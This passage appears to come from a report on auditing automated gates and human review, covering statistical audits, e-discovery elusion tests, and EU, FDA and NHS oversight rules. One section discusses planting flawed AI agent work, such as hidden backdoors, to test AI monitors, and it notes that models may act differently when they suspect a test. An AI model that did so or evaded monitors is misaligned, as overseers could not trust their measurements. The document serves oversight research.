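After 3,000 clean audits, a manager could truthfully report that at least 99.9% of withheld cases are harmless. But the gate might have caught only 500 of 1,500 harmful cases, or it might have missed none, and the audit results are consistent with both. At a minute per case, 3,000 audits take 50 hours and 54,000 take 900 hours.

The rule also assumes that the auditors chose the cases at random. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), a study of AI judges that check answers for factual errors, uses the rule to put an upper limit of about 10% on missed errors among answers that a judge had passed, correctly according to the automatic labels. The researchers took these answers from a list with at most 12 cases of each type, so the limit describes that list better than it describes everything the judge would pass in ordinary use.

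### Two audits of AI filters

Li, Sha and Chen (2026), in *TensorBound*, audited an AI filter they had used in their own research on one kind of fault in the software that runs AI models. In this fault, the software loses track of information such as where a piece of data is stored. AI models screened 7,509 public reports and excluded 6,729. People examined the other 780 and confirmed that 264 described the fault.

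Two reviewers then read 600 randomly chosen exclusions without seeing the models' decisions, and found four reports that the filter should have kept. At that rate, all 6,729 exclusions would contain about 45. The filter had therefore found 264 of roughly 309 relevant reports, a sensitivity of 85%. Because this estimate is based on only four missed reports, the true number of misses could be anywhere from 14 to 111, and the sensitivity from 70% to 95%.

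The audit's pass mark was 95% of exclusions correct, and the filter scored 99.3% in the sample. But it would also have passed if the reviewers had found 21 misses, which would imply about 235 in total and a sensitivity of only 53%. The researchers did calculate sensitivity, and a pass mark for it would have been more useful.

The reviewers drew their 600 reports in three batches of 200. The first batch contained no misses, the second contained three and the third contained one. Someone who had read only the first batch might have thought the filter missed nothing, while someone who had read only the second would have estimated about 100 misses and a sensitivity of 72%.

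If a gate misses most harmful cases, a much smaller audit is enough to show it. *Catching One in Five* tests an AI judge that checks an ordering assistant for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one batch of 100 test conversations, people confirmed 23 defects and the judge's gate flagged none of the conversations. By the rule of three, the gate probably catches no more than 13% of such defects. Across several batches, it caught about 18% of the recurring problems people had found. This figure is rough, and the gate might do better with ordinary customers, because the test conversations included an unusually large share of complicated orders.

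The audit also showed why the gate, the step that passed or failed each conversation, had flagged nothing. The judge had noted suspected faults in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 concerned order confirmations or the contents of the shopping cart, and the judge had scored 113 of those under "brand voice" because its form had no better category. The gate ignored both the scores and the notes. It failed a conversation only if the assistant crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. A more perceptive judge would not have changed the results unless someone also connected its findings to the gate.

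No statistical correction could have replaced the human review. A standard formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, estimates the true rate of defects from the rate of flags and the gate's known error rates. If a gate catches 20% of defects, raises no false alarms and flags 10% of conversations, then half of all conversations have defects. If the same gate flags nothing, the formula gives an estimate of zero. The 20% figure also has to come from an audit.

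Human auditors also miss defects. When two people independently checked 80 of the ordering conversations, one marked 15 as defective and the other marked nine, with eight in common. An audit with a single reader probably undercounts the defects a gate misses.

### Reading more of the borderline cases

Auditors could have used the judge's notes to decide which conversations to read first. Most gates produce a score that can be used the same way, since a case just below the threshold is usually more likely to be a miss than one far below it.

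Suppose a gate withholds 100,000 cases, of which 5,000 are borderline. It has missed 100 harmful cases among the borderline ones and 19 among the other 95,000. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about one miss, which is too few to learn much from. A sample of 800 borderline cases and 200 others would contain about 16 misses.

The auditors then have to weight the results. Each borderline case they read stands for 6.25 cases, so 16 misses imply about 100 in that group. If they instead applied the rate of 16 in 1,000 to everything the gate withheld, they would estimate 1,600 misses instead of about 119. They also learn less about the remaining 95,000 cases. Even if all 200 they read from that group are clean, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1,400 misses.

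Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a similar choice for people who test automated graders. A natural sample of 100 items might include only two defects, so missing one lowers the grader's measured sensitivity by 50 percentage points. Taking 40 items from each category gives a steadier figure, but the results must be weighted, and someone must already know which items are defective.

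*Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (2026), a review of research on the heat that human activity adds to cities, used the screening's confidence levels to guide its checks of rejected papers. Of the 2,343 rejections, the researchers checked 90 made with high confidence and 60 made with medium confidence. Nine of the 60 deserved another look, and further screening recovered 12 papers. The researchers accepted the high-confidence rejections without further review because their sample put the miss rate in that group below about 4%. Depending on the size of the group, this could still mean as many as 90 missed papers, compared with 580 in the collection.

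Audits that focus on the cases a gate was least sure about are likely to miss the errors it made confidently. Three of the aggressive breast tumours mentioned earlier had low AI scores, so auditors who concentrated on borderline mammograms would probably have missed them.

Some filters accept or reject cases without scoring them, so reviewers have no borderline cases to check for errors. *Gender, Sexual Orientation, and the One-Year Refugee Bar* (2026), a study of Canadian refugee decisions, used such a filter to collect court rulings, searching their text for the names of two divisions of the Immigration and Refugee Board. A manual check of 50 excluded rulings found one refugee case that mentioned only the board. Follow-up checks suggested that the filter was missing 5% to 7% of refugee cases, nearly all from 2006 to 2016, when judges often didn't name the division.

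The researchers were also somewhat lucky to find the gap. If 2% of the excluded rulings were refugee cases, a random check of 50 would include none about a third of the time. But a check limited to borderline cases could not have found this kind of gap, so every audit needs some cases chosen at random from everything the gate withheld.

### Discarded documents in lawsuits

In a lawsuit, each side may have to hand over the documents relevant to the other side's requests. A large company can have millions of documents, so keyword searches or ranking software determine which ones its lawyers read. People can badly misjudge how well these searches work. *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* (O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, 2024) describes a 1985 experiment in which experienced searchers stopped when they believed they had found 75% of the relevant documents, but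 had actually found 20%.

Lawyers call the discarded documents the null set and the relevant share of them elusion. An elusion test estimates this share from a random sample. In 2018 the drug company Mallinckrodt, facing claims about the price of its medicine Acthar, objected that such a test would be expensive. The US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois rejected the objection in its *Order Establishing Production Protocol for Electronically Stored Information* (2018). The judge reasoned that keyword searches were certain to miss some relevant documents and that a random sample could show how many. Mallinckrodt had offered no evidence that the cost would be unreasonable.

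The plaintiffs had asked for a sample with 95% confidence and a 2% margin of error, which requires about 2,400 documents. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) notes the profession's "odd fixation" on the number 2,399. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) objects that choosing a sample size by its margin of error makes the results look more precise than they are, because the margin doesn't apply to the share of relevant documents found.

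A patent case about cooling fans worn around the neck illustrates the objection. According to the ruling on the legal website FindLaw, one company sampled 2,397 of 590,706 discarded documents and found two relevant ones. That suggests about 490 relevant documents among all those discarded, though the number could plausibly be anywhere from 60 to 1,800. The company's sensitivity would be at least 96% if it had already found 50,000 relevant documents, but could be anywhere from 22% to 89% if it had found 500.

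An elusion test of unread documents also measures only the step that decides which documents reach reviewers. The law firm Redgrave compared two ways of reviewing 45,004 documents from an archive of opioid litigation. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* reports that generative AI found 88% of the relevant documents, while a team of 24 people using older ranking software found 64%.

*The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, reports that an elusion test had put the team's figure at 100% because it found no relevant documents among those the software had discarded. The 64% came from an expert who read a random sample of the whole collection without knowing how the team had classified each document. Most of the missed documents were therefore ones that reviewers had read and wrongly marked as irrelevant, an error that a sample of unread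 documents can't detect.

Auditors have to sample both the cases withheld from reviewers and the cases reviewers rejected to count the misses at each stage. ACEDS gives a hypothetical example with five million documents.

| What happened to the documents | Number | Relevant in the sample | Estimated relevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers accepted them | 250,000 | 450 of 500 | 225,000 |
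| Reviewers rejected them | 750,000 | 200 of 500 | 300,000 |
| Nobody read them | 4,000,000 | 40 of 2,000 | 80,000 |

Sampling only the unread documents suggests that the review found 250,000 of 330,000 relevant documents, or 76%. Sampling all three groups gives 225,000 of 605,000, or 37%. The example assumes very careless reviewers, and its author works for an e-discovery firm and has advised plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter tests. But courts in cases against Uber and over insulin prices have also rejected proposals to rely on an elusion sample alone. The law firm Sidley explains that the null set in the neck-fan case included documents that reviewers had rejected.

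The sample also has to cover what earlier filters removed. ACEDS describes a search that first applies keywords, which find half of the relevant documents, and then software that finds 70% of those, so the search finds 35% of the relevant documents overall. An audit of only the documents the software discarded would not show that the keywords had missed half of the relevant ones.

O'Halloran and colleagues compared the two kinds of test in an Irish lawsuit over the failure of an insurer. For five of the six topics with results from both tests, the elusion test gave a sensitivity 16 to 36 percentage points higher than blind sampling of all the groups. For the sixth, it gave 40%, compared with 54% from blind sampling. Two of the researchers had a conflict of interest because they had developed a competitor to the software under test.

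They partly blame the original reviewers, who knew that the discarded documents weren't supposed to contain anything relevant. But when an independent person reread the same elusion samples, the estimated sensitivity rose for six of the ten topics and fell for only three. It dropped from 91% to 40% for one topic and rose from 67% to 93% for another. When a sample contains only a few relevant documents, the reader's judgement can matter as much as the sample's size.

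### Planted cases

Audits for rare misses are slow because almost every case the auditor reads is harmless. Planted errors avoid this problem because the organisation knows where they are. If a workflow catches 90 of 100 planted errors, it probably catches between 82% and 95% of errors of that kind. An equally precise estimate from naturally occurring errors could require auditing tens of thousands of cases.

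Pistillo and colleagues point to two established uses. The US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto the X-ray pictures airport screeners check, and records how often the screeners spot them. Clinical laboratories must test samples for which the regulator, but not the laboratory, knows the results. They must test these alongside samples from real patients or face sanctions.

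Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to run a similar test by planting flawed AI work, such as a code change with a hidden way in for attackers, across all of their agents' activity. The company would then count how many flaws got past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. They also suggest planting flawed proposals for major decisions, such as whether to release a model, to see whether the people in charge reject them. Apollo Research has already tested AI monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI with planted flaws, but not the human reviewers.

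Planted flaws test only the stages they pass through. Suppose the company plants 100 at the start of the workflow. The monitors flag 60, a filter passes on 45 of those, and reviewers recognise 36, so the workflow has caught 36%. If the company had put the flaws straight into the reviewers' queue, it would have measured a catch rate of 80% and learned nothing about the monitors or the filter. Airport tests have the same limitation. The weapon exists only in the X-ray image, so the test can't show whether the machine would have revealed a real one.

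Planted cases can also make a workflow look better than it is. Pistillo and colleagues warn that people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test. Even reviewers who suspect nothing may do better, because the planted cases make errors more common. Adding 100 planted errors to a queue with ten real ones gives reviewers eleven times as many errors to find. A company can reduce this effect by planting a few errors at a time, but getting a reliable figure then takes longer. The company also has to track every planted error, because one that everyone misses could end up in a real product.

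Even a simple planted case can reveal that a gate has stopped working. At the start of each shift, staff at the leukaemia laboratory run a prepared file through the whole process, and the system compares the output with a stored result. This shows whether the software is running as it should, though not how much cancer the process misses. A daily test request on Anthropic's contractor platforms would probably have shown within a day that the filters against biological weapons were off.

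The main weakness of planted errors is that they cover only the kinds of error the testers thought of. Suppose those kinds make up 60 of every 100 real errors, and the workflow catches 95% of them but only 10% of the rest. The tests would show a sensitivity of 95%, while the true figure would be 61%. Planting more errors of the same kinds would make the 95% estimate more precise but would not correct this gap.

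The designers of the Canadian text filter could have tested it with hundreds of planted rulings that named one of the two divisions, and it would have found them all. Exposing the gap would have required a planted ruling that named only the board, and if the designers had thought of one, they would presumably have widened the filter straight away.

A random audit can find errors that nobody foresaw, but only if they are common enough to turn up in the sample. Once it has found one, the organisation can plant similar cases to check that the corrected gate catches them. Both methods will probably miss an error that is rare and unforeseen, which may be discovered only through an independent channel such as a patient's complaint.

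## What rules on human oversight require

An organisation can audit the cases its gate withholds from reviewers, but audits take time and may turn up embarrassing errors, so many organisations will do them only if a rule requires it. A rule that requires human review doesn't necessarily require an audit, or even ensure that reviewers receive the information they need.

### The European Union's AI Act

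Article 14 of the AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices and systems that help decide who receives public benefits. The consolidated text of July 2026, available online as the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

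- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for malfunctions and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

This requires more than having somebody look at the output. For example, the Dutch officials who received a high-risk rating without the reasons for it could hardly have interpreted it correctly.

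Article 14 doesn't mention cases that never reach a person. If software closed some mammograms on its own, a hospital's radiologists would have no reason to open one of them rather than another, even though the hospital could argue that they are free to override the software on any of them because the images are still on file.

The article arguably covers withheld cases anyway, because overseers must be able to detect malfunctions, and a gate that starts missing more cancers is malfunctioning. Flagged cases alone can't reveal this, so a regulator could conclude that overseers need a sample of the withheld ones. However, the text doesn't mention sampling or set a limit on misses, and a hospital might claim that watching for error messages and sudden changes in the number of flags is proportionate. Until a court or regulator settles the question, relying on the stricter reading would be unwise.

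The article's strictest requirement is that two competent people separately confirm a remote biometric identification, such as a face recognised in camera footage, before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities. The requirement protects people from false matches, which are probably a greater danger than missed ones. But if the system fails to recognise a missing child, the two people have no match to check.

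The European Commission's *Article 26*, as worded before the July 2026 amendments, requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give overseers training, authority and support, and to report serious incidents. They must also keep each system's automatic logs for at least six months, and longer if the system's purpose calls for it. A missed breast cancer can take up to three years to appear, so a hospital that kept its logs for only six months might be unable to find out whether the gate had closed the case.

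These requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 14 may never fully apply to medical devices. RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* explains that the Commission can lift requirements that device law already covers. A Commission proposal from December 2025 would go further and, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells, exempt medical devices from all but a few of the Act's provisions.

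### Independent review under US guidance

In the United States, software for diagnosing or treating disease normally counts as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. Congress exempted software that advises clinicians if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely mainly on the software. The latest version of the FDA's guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026), explains how the agency interprets the criteria, but it isn't binding. Software that fails a criterion remains a medical device, which doesn't make it illegal.

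The FDA is much more specific than the EU about what a reviewer should receive. It recommends that developers tell clinicians which data the software uses, how it works, and how it performed in clinical studies. Clinicians should also learn when a patient's data are missing, corrupted or unexpected. In the earlier penicillin allergy example, a clinician who learned that the software had found no allergy entry could check the record.

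The FDA also treats time as a condition for review. Software for urgent decisions can't meet the fourth criterion, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to check the basis of its advice.

One of the agency's examples shows how demanding the criterion can be. A program uses medical records and mammography reports to suggest follow-up options. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and clinicians have plenty of time to consider its suggestions. It still fails the criterion because the clinicians can't tell which information it used, whether the results would hold for their own patients, or which factors led to a suggestion.

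The FDA also advises developers to avoid overloading clinicians and to put the most relevant information first. This is sensible, but it leaves developers to decide what is most relevant, and a developer who judges wrongly could hide a fact the clinician needs.

Software that analyses medical images can't qualify for the exemption, even if it explains its results clearly, because another criterion excludes it. Programs that sort retinal photographs, mammograms or pictures of skin lesions therefore remain devices. Other rules set the requirements for devices, so the guidance sets no conditions for human review of the images these programs flag or withhold.

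The FDA doesn't treat all triage software that works from written findings alike. A program that uses a radiologist's report to indicate whether a stroke patient should go to a major stroke centre is a device, partly because the decision is urgent. But the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device requirements against a program that recommends either conservative treatment or referral to a spine surgeon for chronic low back pain, provided that it meets the other criteria and a clinician reviews the recommendation. That clinician can disagree with a recommendation against referral, but the surgeon has no chance to do so because patients who aren't referred never reach them.

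The FDA's description of automation bias includes failing to act because the software gave no prompt. But the fourth criterion concerns the recommendations that software presents, and a clinician who receives no recommendation has nothing to review. Alarms for sepsis and stroke don't qualify for the exemption, so the agency would have to address this risk through its rules for devices.

### When NHS software may act alone

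UK policy on DERM, the skin-cancer software, addresses withheld cases directly by setting conditions for discharging patients without a second human look. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and technologies, has conditionally recommended using DERM for three years while its maker gathers more evidence. NICE's *Recommendations* call for regular monitoring of the software's performance and for a clinician to review cases from people with black or brown skin, for whom there is little evidence of its accuracy.

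NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* adds that patients should give informed consent. A hospital should consider starting with a "second read", in which a clinician also reviews the case, and can move to autonomous use "once there is local confidence in implementation practices". Skin Analytics, which makes the software, dates this wording to December 2025 in *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care*.

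NICE's *Committee discussion* reports that, according to the group that assessed the evidence, a second read could raise the share of cancers detected to about 98% if the software alone detects 95%. About 6% of urgent referrals turn out to be skin cancer, so 100,000 people would include 6,000 with cancer. The second read would reduce the number missed from 300 to 120, finding 60% of the cancers the software missed.

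The second readers would also have many cases to review. At the 42% specificity used in the company's economic model, the software would propose discharging about 40,000 of the 100,000 people, which means about 220 reviews for each extra cancer found. In one study, second readers overturned 40% to 50% of the proposed discharges. At that rate, 16,000 to 20,000 people would go on to further assessment. England is short of dermatologists, so ending the second read could let other patients see one sooner.

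How the software compares with doctors is less clear. In one study it detected 94% of cancers, while dermatologists working from photographs detected 97%. In another it detected 96%, while dermatologists who saw patients in person detected 93.8%. NICE's committee found no evidence that the software was less sensitive, but neither study tested for equivalence. In the company's NHS data, its sensitivity was 97%, but only 27,747 of the 85,955 lesions came from hospital use of a recent version and had outcomes suitable for calculating sensitivity.

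The condition of "local confidence" is also vague. NHS England gives no minimum number of second reads and no acceptable miss rate. Confidence in "implementation practices" might mean only that staff take good photographs and referrals go to the right clinic.

If a hospital checks 300 proposed discharges and finds no cancer, then by the rule of three, up to 1% of the patients it discharges could still have cancer. In the example above, that would be 400 people, more than the 300 cancers the software would miss at 95% sensitivity. The check may also find cancers, as Earnshaw and colleagues found four in a similar number of reviews.

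After a hospital ends the second read, a missed cancer can still be found if the patient comes back. Patients whose lesions the software classifies as benign are advised to keep watching them and to seek help if anything changes. These return visits can reveal missed cancers independently of the software, though a reassuring result may make patients slower to come back.

The NHS could also look for missed cancers by matching the records of discharged patients to later cancer registrations. NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) lists the national cancer registry as a possible data source and calls for accuracy figures from autonomous use, but it doesn't specifically require this matching. It also classes evidence on workload and on accuracy in darker skin as essential, and evidence comparing DERM's accuracy with that of remote dermatology as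 supporting.

Requiring a match seems worthwhile because it would take very little of dermatologists' time. Analysts would have to distinguish a missed cancer from a new one elsewhere on the skin, and some cancers would take years to appear.

### Whether review deserves this much trust

These policies are based on the assumptions that a person can make AI safer and can answer for the decision. The best evidence for the first assumption is that even imperfect review catches serious errors, including perhaps 60% of the cancers that the skin software, DERM, would miss. A dermatologist can also recognise conditions other than the six kinds of benign lesion and two kinds of precancerous lesion that DERM can classify. A clinician with the authority to override the software can respond to a patient's objection immediately.

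Holding clinicians accountable for an error is harder to defend when they can't see it. A radiologist can fairly be held responsible for overlooking a tumour on a scan, but not for a scan that the software closed before anyone opened it. Whoever chose the software's threshold for closing scans is more responsible for that error.

Some critics think review overburdens clinicians even when they have the whole case. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026), a BMJ article, describes a doctor who examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and judges a lump to be a harmless cyst. An AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the warning may lead to an unnecessary biopsy. If the doctor overrides it, they have to document the reasons and reassure the patient, and they may be liable if the AI was right. The extra work and legal risk may lead a busy doctor to accept warnings they don't believe.

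This doctor already has the patient and the images, so better information about the case would help only a little. More time and clearer legal protection might help more. Toro-Tobon argues that the present approach shifts responsibility from developers to doctors, who can't be a reliable failsafe. Two years earlier, in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) warned against relying too much on doctors' watchfulness.

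Defenders of human review can reply that overload is a reason to review fewer cases, or to choose them better, rather than to abandon review. But software usually does the choosing, so the more seriously a hospital takes overload, the more likely it is to install software that selects which cases reach the reviewer.

*Who's really in the loop* (Abulibdeh, 2026), a viewpoint article in the Lancet, describes review of medical AI as closer to "symbolic reassurance" than to real protection. One reason is that clinicians have too little time to question the output, especially in poorer countries, where one clinician may care for a very large number of patients. Another is that a single reviewer can't easily notice harm that falls mainly on particular groups. The Dutch officials who reviewed one file at a time had this difficulty.

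Some kinds of review are more than "symbolic". The doctors in the children's emergency department caught most of the unsupported statements in AI drafts, but few of the wrongly expanded abbreviations.

Abulibdeh proposes treating AI as one input to a clinical discussion, giving communities the power to suspend harmful systems, and moving liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and use AI. Moving liability would give hospitals and developers a stronger reason to look for problems, but it might do little about gate misses unless somebody counts them. Communities are unlikely to suspend a gate for misses they don't know about, and patients can't sue over a cancer if they never learn that the software missed it.

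Others would let some systems act alone, but would require stronger evidence first. *Clinician in the AI Loop*, by Hardian Health, a consultancy that advises makers of medical AI, argues that manufacturers use clinicians to shift risk away from their products. It suggests that manufacturers with enough evidence should claim that clinicians can rely on their software directly. One example is a tool from Oxipit, a Hardian client, that reports normal chest X-rays by itself and removes them from radiologists' worklists. People regularly audit a sample of its output.

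There is a good case for this. A manufacturer has to prove its product is safe if it promises safe autonomous use, but it can leave missed cases to the clinician if it calls the product an aid. An audit also provides information about withheld cases that ordinary review doesn't. Human reading sometimes finds very little, as with the German mammograms tagged as normal.

However, evidence from one hospital or period may not hold in another, as with the mammography software in London. The audit also has to be large enough to find rare misses, and Hardian doesn't say how large that is. Hardian is also concerned that clinicians who rely on AI will lose their skills. This risk may be greater with autonomous software, because radiologists who rarely read normal X-rays would get less practice at the task the auditors have to perform.

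### Disclosing detection rates for the whole chain

AI companies now choose what to disclose about the review of their AI agents, and each uses its own measures. In a proposal published by Apollo Research in November 2026, Pistillo and colleagues recommend that a US standards centre write a common minimum standard for the results companies must report.

The main figure would be the miss rate from the planted-flaw test described earlier, which covers human reviewers as well as AI monitors. Companies would also report how long it takes to flag a problem, start reviewing it, and fix it. They would separately report any flags that AI agents resolve without human review. Outside experts or government assessors would check the figures, which could be given to the government in confidence, published in safety reports, or both.

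The test has to include activity that the monitors never check. Suppose monitors check 60% of agents' activity and flag 90% of the flaws in it, and reviewers recognise 80% of the flaws they receive. A company that planted flaws only in the monitored activity would report a detection rate of 72%. If it planted them across all activity, as Pistillo and colleagues propose, the rate would be 43%, because nobody would find the flaws in the unmonitored 40%.

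A company could still improve its figure by planting obvious flaws, so the standard would need to control how difficult they are to detect. If every company used the same published set, developers might tune their monitors to it. Independent assessors could reduce both problems by choosing new flaws for each test, but companies might not give them the access they need. Pistillo and colleagues note that redactions hid most of the decisive evidence in the most extensive independent assessment so far.

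### Which rules would expose a bad gate

In the earlier example of verification bias, a gate withheld 40 of 100 harmful cases while the organisation's records showed a sensitivity of 100%. The table shows the result of testing each rule against that gate.

| Rule or proposal | Would it reveal the 40 withheld cases? |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Only if regulators interpret monitoring to include withheld cases |
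| FDA's independent-review criterion | No, because it covers only recommendations that clinicians receive |
| NHS second read | Yes, except for cases the second reader also misses |
| NHS autonomous use | Only if patients return or someone checks later cancer diagnoses |
| Apollo's disclosure proposal | It would probably show that the gate was weak, if the planted flaws resembled the 40 cases |

Of these, only the NHS second read would find the actual cases, and hospitals can stop it for most patients once they feel confident. Permanently reading a random sample would take less work than reading everything. England's eye-screening programme already has such a rule, which requires a check of a random 10% of the results its first graders mark as normal.

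The same rule would send a person 900 of the 9,000 cases this gate withheld. The sample would contain about four of the 40 harmful cases, and the chance of it containing none is under 2%. More than 99% of the audited cases would still be harmless, so the rule would also need to set a minimum sensitivity for the gate.
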